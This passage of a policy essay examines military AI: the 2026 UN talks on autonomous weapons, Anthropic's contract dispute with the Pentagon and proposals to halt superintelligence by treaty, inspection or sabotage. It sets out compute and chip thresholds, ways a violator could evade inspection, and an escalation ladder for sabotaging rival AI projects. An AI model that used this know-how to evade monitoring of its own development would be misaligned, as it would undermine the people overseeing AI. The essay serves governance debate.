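This is the most useful part of the paper, because it explains how weak measures could prevent a war even though each would fail to convince a determined cynic. It also implies that politicians and company executives are creating danger when they boast that American AI will soon be unbeatable, because they remove the doubts that make it possible to reassure a rival. The argument is still theoretical and depends on the rival weighing probabilities calmly. A government in a crisis may not do so, and its doubts will shrink as AI improves. Reassurance is therefore likely to work better before a lead becomes obvious.

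Some strategists doubt that states can ever trust each other this far, and would rather deter a runaway project by threatening to sabotage it.

### Biological weapons after 1969

The United States gave up a whole class of weapons while keeping a powerful army. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defences such as vaccines. The country destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. Nixon's advisers thought that germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use in battle, and that nuclear weapons could deter a biological attack. They also worried that an American programme would encourage poorer countries to develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

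The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It had no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, and it secretly expanded its programme soon after signing. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

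People who want democracies to stay ahead in AI can cite this story in support, because a dictatorship signed the treaty and cheated for about twenty years, and Western intelligence services could not prove it. The story also casts doubt on Amodei's hope that fear of bioterrorism will lead dictators to accept limits on biological weapons, since the Soviet leadership had the same reason to be afraid and built the weapons anyway.

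Supporters of restraint can reply that the United States lost very little. Its nuclear forces still deterred the Soviet Union, and Moscow could not intimidate anyone with weapons it denied having. The known victims of the Soviet programme were Soviet citizens. Nixon's decision also made the treaty possible, and the great majority of countries have since joined it. The United States protected itself in the way the opening calculation suggests, by giving up a weapon that had little military value and posed real dangers.

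The case also shows how badly sincere restraint can fail to reassure an adversary. Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy director before he defected, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. That belief may have been partly an excuse, since it suited people who wanted to continue the work. Nixon had made a sacrifice by destroying the stockpile, but without inspections Soviet officials could easily convince themselves that he had kept something back.

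The analogy with AI is weakest on military value. Nixon gave up biological weapons, which his generals hardly wanted. If AI becomes as important as Amodei expects, a government that gives up one of AI's main military uses will sacrifice much more, and a rival that cheats will gain far more than the Soviet Union did.

### The votes on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed giving up autonomous weapons for longer than any other military AI capability. The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has repeatedly voted for action on them. In December 2024, 166 states supported a resolution calling for further talks. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Israel were among 15 that abstained. In November 2025, the United States joined Russia in voting against the next resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

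The 2026 resolution called on states to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, and 163 states supported it in the First Committee in October, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). But General Assembly resolutions aren't binding. The talks that could produce a treaty take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts landmines and bans blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

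Governments have found it hard to agree even on principles. At a February 2026 summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a non-binding declaration on matters such as human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China both declined to sign.

### What happened in Geneva

An expert group spent years preparing for the convention's review conference in November 2026. In early September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. But American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending the draft, and removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which also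 relays the Guardian's reporting from the conference.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama went to the review conference with a proposal to start negotiating rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday and that its procedural objections forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings.

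Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, gives the most detailed account of the final night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He reports that a clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but gave way step by step to win over Russia and the United States. By about two in the morning, the draft would have had states "negotiate" an instrument containing prohibitions and restrictions, without saying whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three.

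On Saturday 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. The expert group will draft it and can recommend whether it should be binding. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and told reporters that a binding instrument was still possible, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Campaigners were harsher, and one of them, Beatrice Fihn, told the Associated Press that delegates were "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

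Accounts of the American role differ. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russian delegation had deliberately delayed the talks, and that the Americans wanted a statement everyone could accept. Both accounts may be accurate, since the United States opposed binding rules but seems to have wanted some agreement. The United States also proposed taking five years to settle a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected this, pointing out that states have negotiated whole treaties in 15 months.

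Besides Russia and the United States, Israel opposed binding commitments, and Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, according to RBC-Ukraine. Some delegates argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient. More than 100 states wanted new law, and Ukraine, China and Iran were among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Ukraine took this position even though it is fighting for survival and its engineers are making drones more autonomous. China's position is harder to interpret, because a state that expects others to block a treaty can support it without expecting to be bound by it. But if the others stopped blocking the treaty, China's earlier support would make it embarrassing to refuse.

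Costa Rica and Japan, the two countries most often cited as examples of peaceful policy, disagreed over whether rules on autonomous weapons should be binding. Costa Rica, which abolished its army after a civil war in 1948, hosted a meeting of Latin American and Caribbean states in 2023 that called for a binding treaty. Because it has no army, it gives up nothing under such a treaty, so it can show other countries that the rule would be desirable but not that an army could operate under it. Japan has a constitution that renounces war, and well-equipped forces that it describes as purely defensive. It has told the UN that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, yet it was among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. Japan practises armed restraint but does not want to be bound to it, so a future government could change course if its neighbours do, and the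 type-shift problem suggests that those neighbours will notice that it has kept this option.

### Whether a ban could be checked

Countries that want new law could negotiate outside the convention, as others did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Without the states that object, they would agree on stronger rules more quickly. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. Rules that the most heavily armed states have not accepted may last only while those states' neighbours feel safe.

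Under a treaty that included the major powers, each would need to be confident that the others were complying. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain why AI makes this unusually difficult. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, inspectors had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Engineers designed equipment that distinguished them by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Inspectors have no comparable way to check an AI system, because no accepted test reveals what it will do. Researchers who study the internal workings of AI models hope to develop one, but their methods cannot yet convince other experts, let alone a suspicious government.

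Compliance is hardest to verify when the banned feature is software. A drone that needs a pilot's approval for each attack and one that doesn't may be physically identical, and a software update after an inspection could turn the first into the second. For AI more broadly, a rival would also have to be sure that no secret data centres were training systems. Another problem is that AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

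Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for formal limits on AI and point to confidence-building measures, which Cold War governments used to reduce risk through openness instead of limits. States might, for example, warn each other before testing autonomous weapons or describe how their officers supervise these weapons. These measures demand much less than a ban and could begin before anyone has solved the inspection problem, but they would do little to stop a government that had decided to cheat.

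But a ban does not always need inspectors. The 1995 protocol against blinding lasers has none, and such lasers have not become ordinary weapons of war. The amount of checking a ban needs depends largely on how much a country would gain by cheating. Armies can manage without blinding lasers, and the United States managed without biological weapons, so neither ban had to be perfect. The Red Cross wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Armies could still use autonomous defences against missiles and drones, where speed matters most and a mistake endangers fewer lives. But in Ukraine, pilots use drones to hunt individual soldiers every day. An army that secretly kept the ability to do this without pilots would have a serious advantage over one that had given it up.

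## When developers refuse some military uses

Governments have not agreed on rules for autonomous weapons, but an AI company can write its own into its contracts. The armed forces can then use its systems for most of their work but must find another supplier or do without AI for the rest. Employees sometimes press their companies to set such limits, and a few resign when the company won't.

These companies and employees accept the army as a customer and object to particular uses, whereas a pacifist would object to selling AI to an army at all. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic Over Who Controls Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the company in the most serious dispute of this kind, allowed the Pentagon to use its Claude models for weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The supporters of Anthropic listed in the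 D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) include Catholic moral theologians, but also retired senior military officers, who are unlikely to be pacifists.

Partial refusal looks more like armed restraint, but a state that forgoes a weapon is making a decision about its own defence, while a company that withholds one is limiting what an elected government can do. The Pentagon's best objection to Anthropic starts from this difference.

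### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to use machine learning to identify objects such as vehicles in drone footage, and Google became one of its contractors. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter in 2018 telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It then published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms.

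The letter was closer to pacifism than Google's promise was, because Google said it would keep working with the armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

Employee protests have not always succeeded. In 2019, Microsoft workers protested against a contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets, but their chief executive, Satya Nadella, kept the contract and said that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms.

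The companies' voluntary policies did not last. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its published rules in January 2024. Google dropped its weapons promise in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, and nobody outside the company could enforce it. Two Google executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies sharing their values should help to support national security. This is a short version of Amodei's case for arming democracies.

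### The contract and the two refusals

American intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Anthropic's rules for military customers were looser than those for the public but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

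In autumn 2025, officials wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a new AI platform for the whole department. They told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, then exchanged emails and draft wording for three months. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

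Another quarrel made matters worse after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. According to media reports that Anthropic placed in the court record, the military had used Claude in the operation. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned this use in a conversation with a software vendor. Nobody has established whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

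Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

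Amodei answered on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, though the Pentagon would have six months to replace Claude. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two separate laws. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach an agreement.

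### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March, and the two courts reached opposite results. The law at issue in California concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this description and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it. She agreed that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from another supplier.

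On 25 September a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law refers to "any person" who might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating how the model works, whatever its motive, and he wrote that he had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she thought Congress meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

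The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, and found the email of 4 March hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The majority in Washington concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company had refused an essential contract term. Lin's explanation fits the government's conduct better, especially the ban on companies doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. But officials could have been both angry about the criticism and worried about the contract.

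Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found no evidence that it could. The military's copy of Claude does not change after installation, and Anthropic can't see the military's prompts or shut the model down. The government later dropped the claim, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes. The majority in Washington relied on a narrower worry, that Anthropic could train its limits into the models it supplies, and a defence system might then fail to engage when its operators expected it to.

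That worry is reasonable, since the armed forces depend on how a company trains each new version. But they depend in the same way on every company that trains models for them, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The ruling may also affect industries well beyond AI. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics contractor would become a supply chain risk by refusing to send its staff into a war zone without enough protection.

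On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one is likely to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

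Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 20 November, when the full court had yet to rule, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities. He also complained that Anthropic's terms prohibited weapons development and battlefield management, which is hard to reconcile with RedState's account that the company had allowed weapons development. Anthropic's victory in California has brought it little practical relief, because the designation that survived in Washington is enough to keep it out of Pentagon work.

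### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon holds that an elected government should decide, within the law, how to defend the country, and that a supplier should have no veto. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can limit what the armed forces do, but the public has no comparable way to remove the head of an AI company. Michael welcomed the September ruling, saying that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

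People who fear AI should take this objection seriously, because many of them also fear that AI companies will become too powerful. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump filed a brief using Anthropic's own warnings about the threats the most advanced AI poses to the world against the company. If the technology is that dangerous, there is a good case for leaving decisions about its use to public officials. But the same danger is a reason to be slower to put AI in charge of weapons, whoever makes the decision.

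Michael's second argument is practical. In a podcast interview, he described a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond, according to an Associated Press article carried by WTOP. He said a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at, so an AI system would have to do it. He considered the risk low because the interception would take place in space, against an object attacking the country. He also asked who could object to a laser that automatically shot down drones approaching a base full of sleeping soldiers.

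This is the strongest case for autonomous weapons, because waiting for a person's approval could get many people killed and the target is a machine. Mistakes are still possible. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries mistook a British jet and an American one for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. An interception in space avoids that mistake because no aircraft fly there, but the laser at the base could still hit one. The argument is also much weaker for drones that hunt soldiers, because there is usually more time to ask a person.

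According to Michael, Anthropic offered an exception when he described the missile example, and another when he described a drone swarm. He then decided that exceptions would not work, because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next twenty years. He wanted a partner who would not "wig out in the middle".

His most damaging claim, made in a court declaration, is that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Nobody could do that with a missile 90 seconds away. If his account is right, the company was asking for something close to a veto over operations. Anthropic disputes parts of his account of the talks, and Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage rules. The two sides could have avoided the problem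 by writing a permanent exception for missile and drone defence into the contract.

### The company's reply

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two refusals. It rejected autonomous weapons because it thought today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to run them, and Amodei told Michael that this judgement came from how the models behaved in testing. Unlike Pope Leo, the company could therefore change its mind if models improved.

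Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was less about the quality of the models than about existing law, which it argued was not written to address the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible. American agencies can, for example, buy information from commercial data brokers that they would need a warrant to collect directly. An analyst could never read all of it, but an AI system could combine it into a profile of every citizen. Michael confirmed that the disagreement was about real practices when he complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people".

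"All lawful uses" is therefore only as protective as the law. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it is a department directive that the department can rewrite. Congress could settle both questions by law, and its limits would have a democratic authority that a company's limits lack. Until it does, the choice is between limits set by companies and limits that the executive sets for itself.

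Anthropic also denied that it wanted a veto. Amodei said that the Pentagon "makes military decisions" and that the company had never objected to particular operations. He repeatedly offered to help the military switch to another supplier if it preferred one. A company that declines a job but helps the customer find another supplier has a veto only if no other supplier is available.

For a time, the Pentagon may have had no supplier other than Anthropic for classified work. Michael admitted in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Hiring several suppliers was enough to fix that weakness, so the Pentagon did not also need to forbid its contractors to deal with Anthropic.

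### Whether refusing only passes the work on

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who needs a job and opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that makes them offers him a post. If he declines, the laboratory will hire someone who will pursue the research much more eagerly. Anyone who judges actions only by their results should apparently tell George to accept. Williams objected that this asks George to treat his deepest commitments as just one more factor to weigh.

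People who criticise AI companies for refusing military work argue that if a careful company turns down the job, a less careful one will do it, and the world will be more dangerous. The laboratory could make much the same argument to George.

Much of what happened to Anthropic supports them. By mid-February, before the deadline, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift their ordinary-user guardrails for Pentagon work, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026), which cites an official who spoke to Axios. One of the three had already accepted "all lawful purposes" for both classified and unclassified work. In March, Michael said all three had accepted those terms. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

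Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers, and expected to finish that month. Work on Maven, the project that Google's employees had persuaded their company to leave, had moved months earlier. Palantir, a data-analysis company, now runs Maven's software, and soldiers on the project use ChatGPT and Grok. Google is also a military supplier again.

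By refusing, Anthropic also lost its influence over military work it had been happy to do. It objected to two uses of Claude, neither of which the Pentagon was pursuing at the time, and lost all the others, including intelligence analysis. If Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, a great deal of ordinary military work is now slightly less safe. But the Pentagon chose that outcome when it could have used other models for the two disputed purposes and kept Claude for everything else.

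The evidence that the new suppliers are less careful is much weaker. Amodei told his staff in an internal memo that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater", but he was writing about a competitor on the day it took his company's customer. Michael said that users on Maven preferred ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either. Neither remark shows which model makes fewer dangerous mistakes.

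How much this matters depends on how much the suppliers differ. Suppose a careful company's system would attack the wrong target in 2 out of 100 strikes, and a careless company's in 3. Refusal by the careful company reduces mistakes on average only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the military then gives up the idea. Nothing in the Anthropic case suggests that the chance was that high. But if the figures were 2.9 and 3, a chance of just over one in thirty would be enough. Anthropic says that none of today's leading models is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which implies that the gap between them is small compared with the danger they share. If so, the argument for staying involved is weak for autonomous weapons and stronger for work such as intelligence analysis, where care in training may make more difference.

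A refusal can also have effects whichever model the military ends up using. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers had accepted the Pentagon's terms. The dispute made public a demand that might otherwise have stayed in contract negotiations, and gave Congress a reason to consider it. Companies have also learned what refusing costs. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), but in November it went public at a value of almost $2 trillion. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might not have survived.

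Refusing may be less effective next time. The Pentagon was vulnerable in February because it relied on one model. Now that it has several, it can replace any supplier that objects. Suppose it has four suppliers, each with a 30 per cent chance of refusing a particular use. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is less than 1 per cent. Companies that want a limit to hold therefore have good reason to ask for a law that binds them all.

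## Force as a safeguard against AI itself

A law that binds every AI company in one country leaves companies elsewhere free to carry on. Police and courts can enforce it at home, but nobody does the same between states. Carlsmith doubts that a world government with a monopoly on force would be desirable even if it made AI safer. Some people who fear AI therefore want armed force, because they think soldiers, spies and military hackers may have to stop a dangerous AI project abroad or protect the public from what AI systems do. Someone can hold this view and still oppose giving the army advanced AI.

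### A ban backed by airstrikes

The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the risk of extinction from AI. His 2023 Time article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called on governments to shut down the large clusters of chips that train the most powerful AI systems, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. Governments and armed forces would get no exemption. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

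Yudkowsky also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would run some risk of one. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that he was asking people to fear a hypothetical catastrophe more than the nuclear war his plan might cause. Yudkowsky accepted that his policy might lead to the use of nuclear weapons, though he did not propose using them.

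Whether it is reasonable to risk nuclear war to prevent extinction from AI depends on how likely extinction is. If a nuclear war would kill five billion people and extinction would kill eight billion, an airstrike that lowered the chance of extinction by five percentage points would save 400 million lives on average. Raising the chance of nuclear war by eight points would cancel that gain. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 per cent should accept at most 1.6 points of extra nuclear risk, even for a strike that removed the danger completely. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is the likely result of building superintelligence with present methods, so his willingness to risk nuclear war follows from his forecast, which few governments share.

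### Inspectors before bombers

MIRI's researchers later worked out how such a ban might operate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. The treaty would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

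The draft limits the computation used to train an AI system, measured in FLOP (single operations on numbers). Anyone could train a system with less than 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to report their plans and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, who could pause the work. Nobody could train a system with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. About 30 models had already exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

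Inspectors cannot measure from outside a building how much computation is done inside, so the treaty would control chips. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. An H100 running at half its peak speed does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years to reach the prohibited level. A hundred would need about four months, cost some $3 million and fit into about a dozen servers. A cluster that small would be very hard to find from the air. But it could not train a model on the scale of the largest ones, since even a thousand H100s would need about three years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

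Better algorithms would make small clusters more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Keeping the same protection would mean lowering the limit of 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. They therefore want to restrict research as well, which they concede is normally a bad idea. Inspectors would interview scientists, place auditors in high-risk organisations and protect whistleblowers. The ban would also cover work on training AI across many scattered computers, because it would help violators evade inspection, a danger that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also considers. Foreign spies would probably notice large secret projects but might miss a few researchers with ordinary computers, and bombing would not help against that kind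 of cheating.

Most of the treaty's enforcement would be civilian work, much of it done by customs officials, factory monitors and chip inspectors. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared chips. A member that suspected cheating could ask for an inspection at short notice. An accused member would have five days to respond to an inquiry, and a council initially made up of the United States and China could demand extra monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions.

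Article XII of the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would let a member sabotage, seize or bomb facilities if it had credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to explain its action publicly, limit harm to civilians where practical, take no territory and stop once the danger had passed. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

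These limits are stricter than Yudkowsky's article implied, but three problems remain. Countries outside the treaty are likely targets, and they have not promised not to retaliate. The council decides by consensus, so either of the two countries best able to build superintelligence could block a finding against itself. The draft also claims support from Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers would reject that claim because training an AI system is not an armed attack. A treaty could provide consent to such strikes only from its members.

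### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A second scheme needs no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers will deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

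Imagine a government watching a rival approach superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it loses control, the system may kill everyone. The watching government faces disaster in both cases, so it has a strong reason to intervene. The rival can work this out too, and so it holds back. If it does not, the other government can escalate:

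1. Its spies find out how far the project has got.
2. Its agents or hackers secretly tamper with the training data, the chips or the model, so that training goes wrong.
3. It openly attacks the data centre's cooling or power supply through computer networks.
4. It bombs the data centre, a step that Hendrycks and his co-authors think is probably unnecessary.
5. It threatens other targets, and the conflict becomes a wider one.

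"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes ways to keep sabotage of AI projects from escalating. Governments should explain in advance what steps they would take, so that a victim of sabotage doesn't mistake it for the start of a general war. They should also build data centres far from cities and avoid attacking ordinary AI services. Burying a data centre would not make a project safe, because construction would take years and a worried rival could attack before it was finished.

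Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt to AI development would hold, because armed forces want the abilities it would prohibit and each government would suspect the others of continuing in secret. They expect states to break a treaty to halt development unless someone threatens force.

### What could go wrong with sabotage

Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* stresses that a government knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack, whereas nobody has settled which step towards superintelligence should provoke a response. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* reaches a similar conclusion by testing mutual sabotage against the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. Sabotage is also useful only if it comes before the project succeeds, while a nuclear power can retaliate after it has been hit.

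Suppose that 2 of every 100 large data centres contain a forbidden project, and that a government's analysts flag nine in ten of those but also one in ten of the rest. They will flag about a dozen of every 100, and only about two of those will contain a forbidden project. A government that attacked on this evidence would be wrong about five times in six. Inspectors could clear most of the wrongly flagged sites before anybody had to decide whether to attack, which is a strong reason to prefer an agreement with inspections.

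Companies need to protect their models from terrorists and thieves, but better security also makes it harder for a foreign government, even one with good intelligence, to see or sabotage the work. For this reason, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a paper by two MIRI researchers, doubts that an arrangement based on the threat of sabotage would be stable. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if projects became almost immune to hacking, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, a situation it calls dangerously unstable.

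The deterrent might also fail because the two sides hold different beliefs. IAPS starts its analysis from what China expects to happen to it if the United States builds superintelligence first. China might not risk a war over the American lead if it expected to catch up soon, and the United States might ignore the threat if it doubted China's resolve.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, because none would let a rival gain an insurmountable advantage. Stabilising measures would make those threats less dangerous. This is a good reason to agree on warnings and hotlines, but a much weaker reason to rely on sabotage as the main protection against AI, because predicting what frightened governments will do doesn't show that the result will be safe. Defenders can fairly add that nuclear red lines were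 vague too, for example over how much pressure on West Berlin would have started a war. But those crises came close enough to disaster that few people would want to repeat them with a new technology.

The paper from MIRI rates the risk of war as high under mutual sabotage and low under an agreed halt. Those are the judgements of researchers who favour a halt, but the two situations do seem to differ in kind, because force under a treaty responds to a violation that other members can examine, while under mutual sabotage each government decides for itself whether to use force.

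### A halt without force

A pacifist could support nearly everything in MIRI's plan. Costa Rica, for example, could register chips, send inspectors, control exports and join sanctions without recreating an army. The difficult clauses concern the use of force by other countries. Under the plan, members would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against countries outside the treaty, and agree that a permitted strike was not an act of aggression. A pacifist government might tolerate a strike it could not prevent, but it could hardly promise to regard one as acceptable, so it would need an exemption from that promise.

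Someone who opposes war because it harms the innocent can't treat sanctions as harmless, since UN sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s caused great hardship among civilians. Refusing to sell the most advanced chips is much easier to defend, because a country can do without them.

If countries cannot use force to uphold the treaty, it has to make cheating slow. Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their existing chips in monitored buildings, but they admit that a government could seize those chips and train a dangerous system before others could react. If countries instead destroyed the chips and closed the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give diplomacy and sanctions time to work. Pacifists therefore have a reason to want stricter chip controls than MIRI does, though these would mean giving up many uses of today's AI.

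*The Manhattan Trap* disputes the need for Yudkowsky's airstrikes on other grounds. It argues that once leaders understood how dangerous an AI arms race would be to all of them, fear of conflict might be enough to keep them in a treaty. This fits Carlsmith's stag hunt and has the same weakness, which is that a leader may not believe in the danger. The fear is also partly fear of war, and leaders fear war only because some states have armies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) regards the risk of defection as substantial because some governments may see an advantage in cheating.

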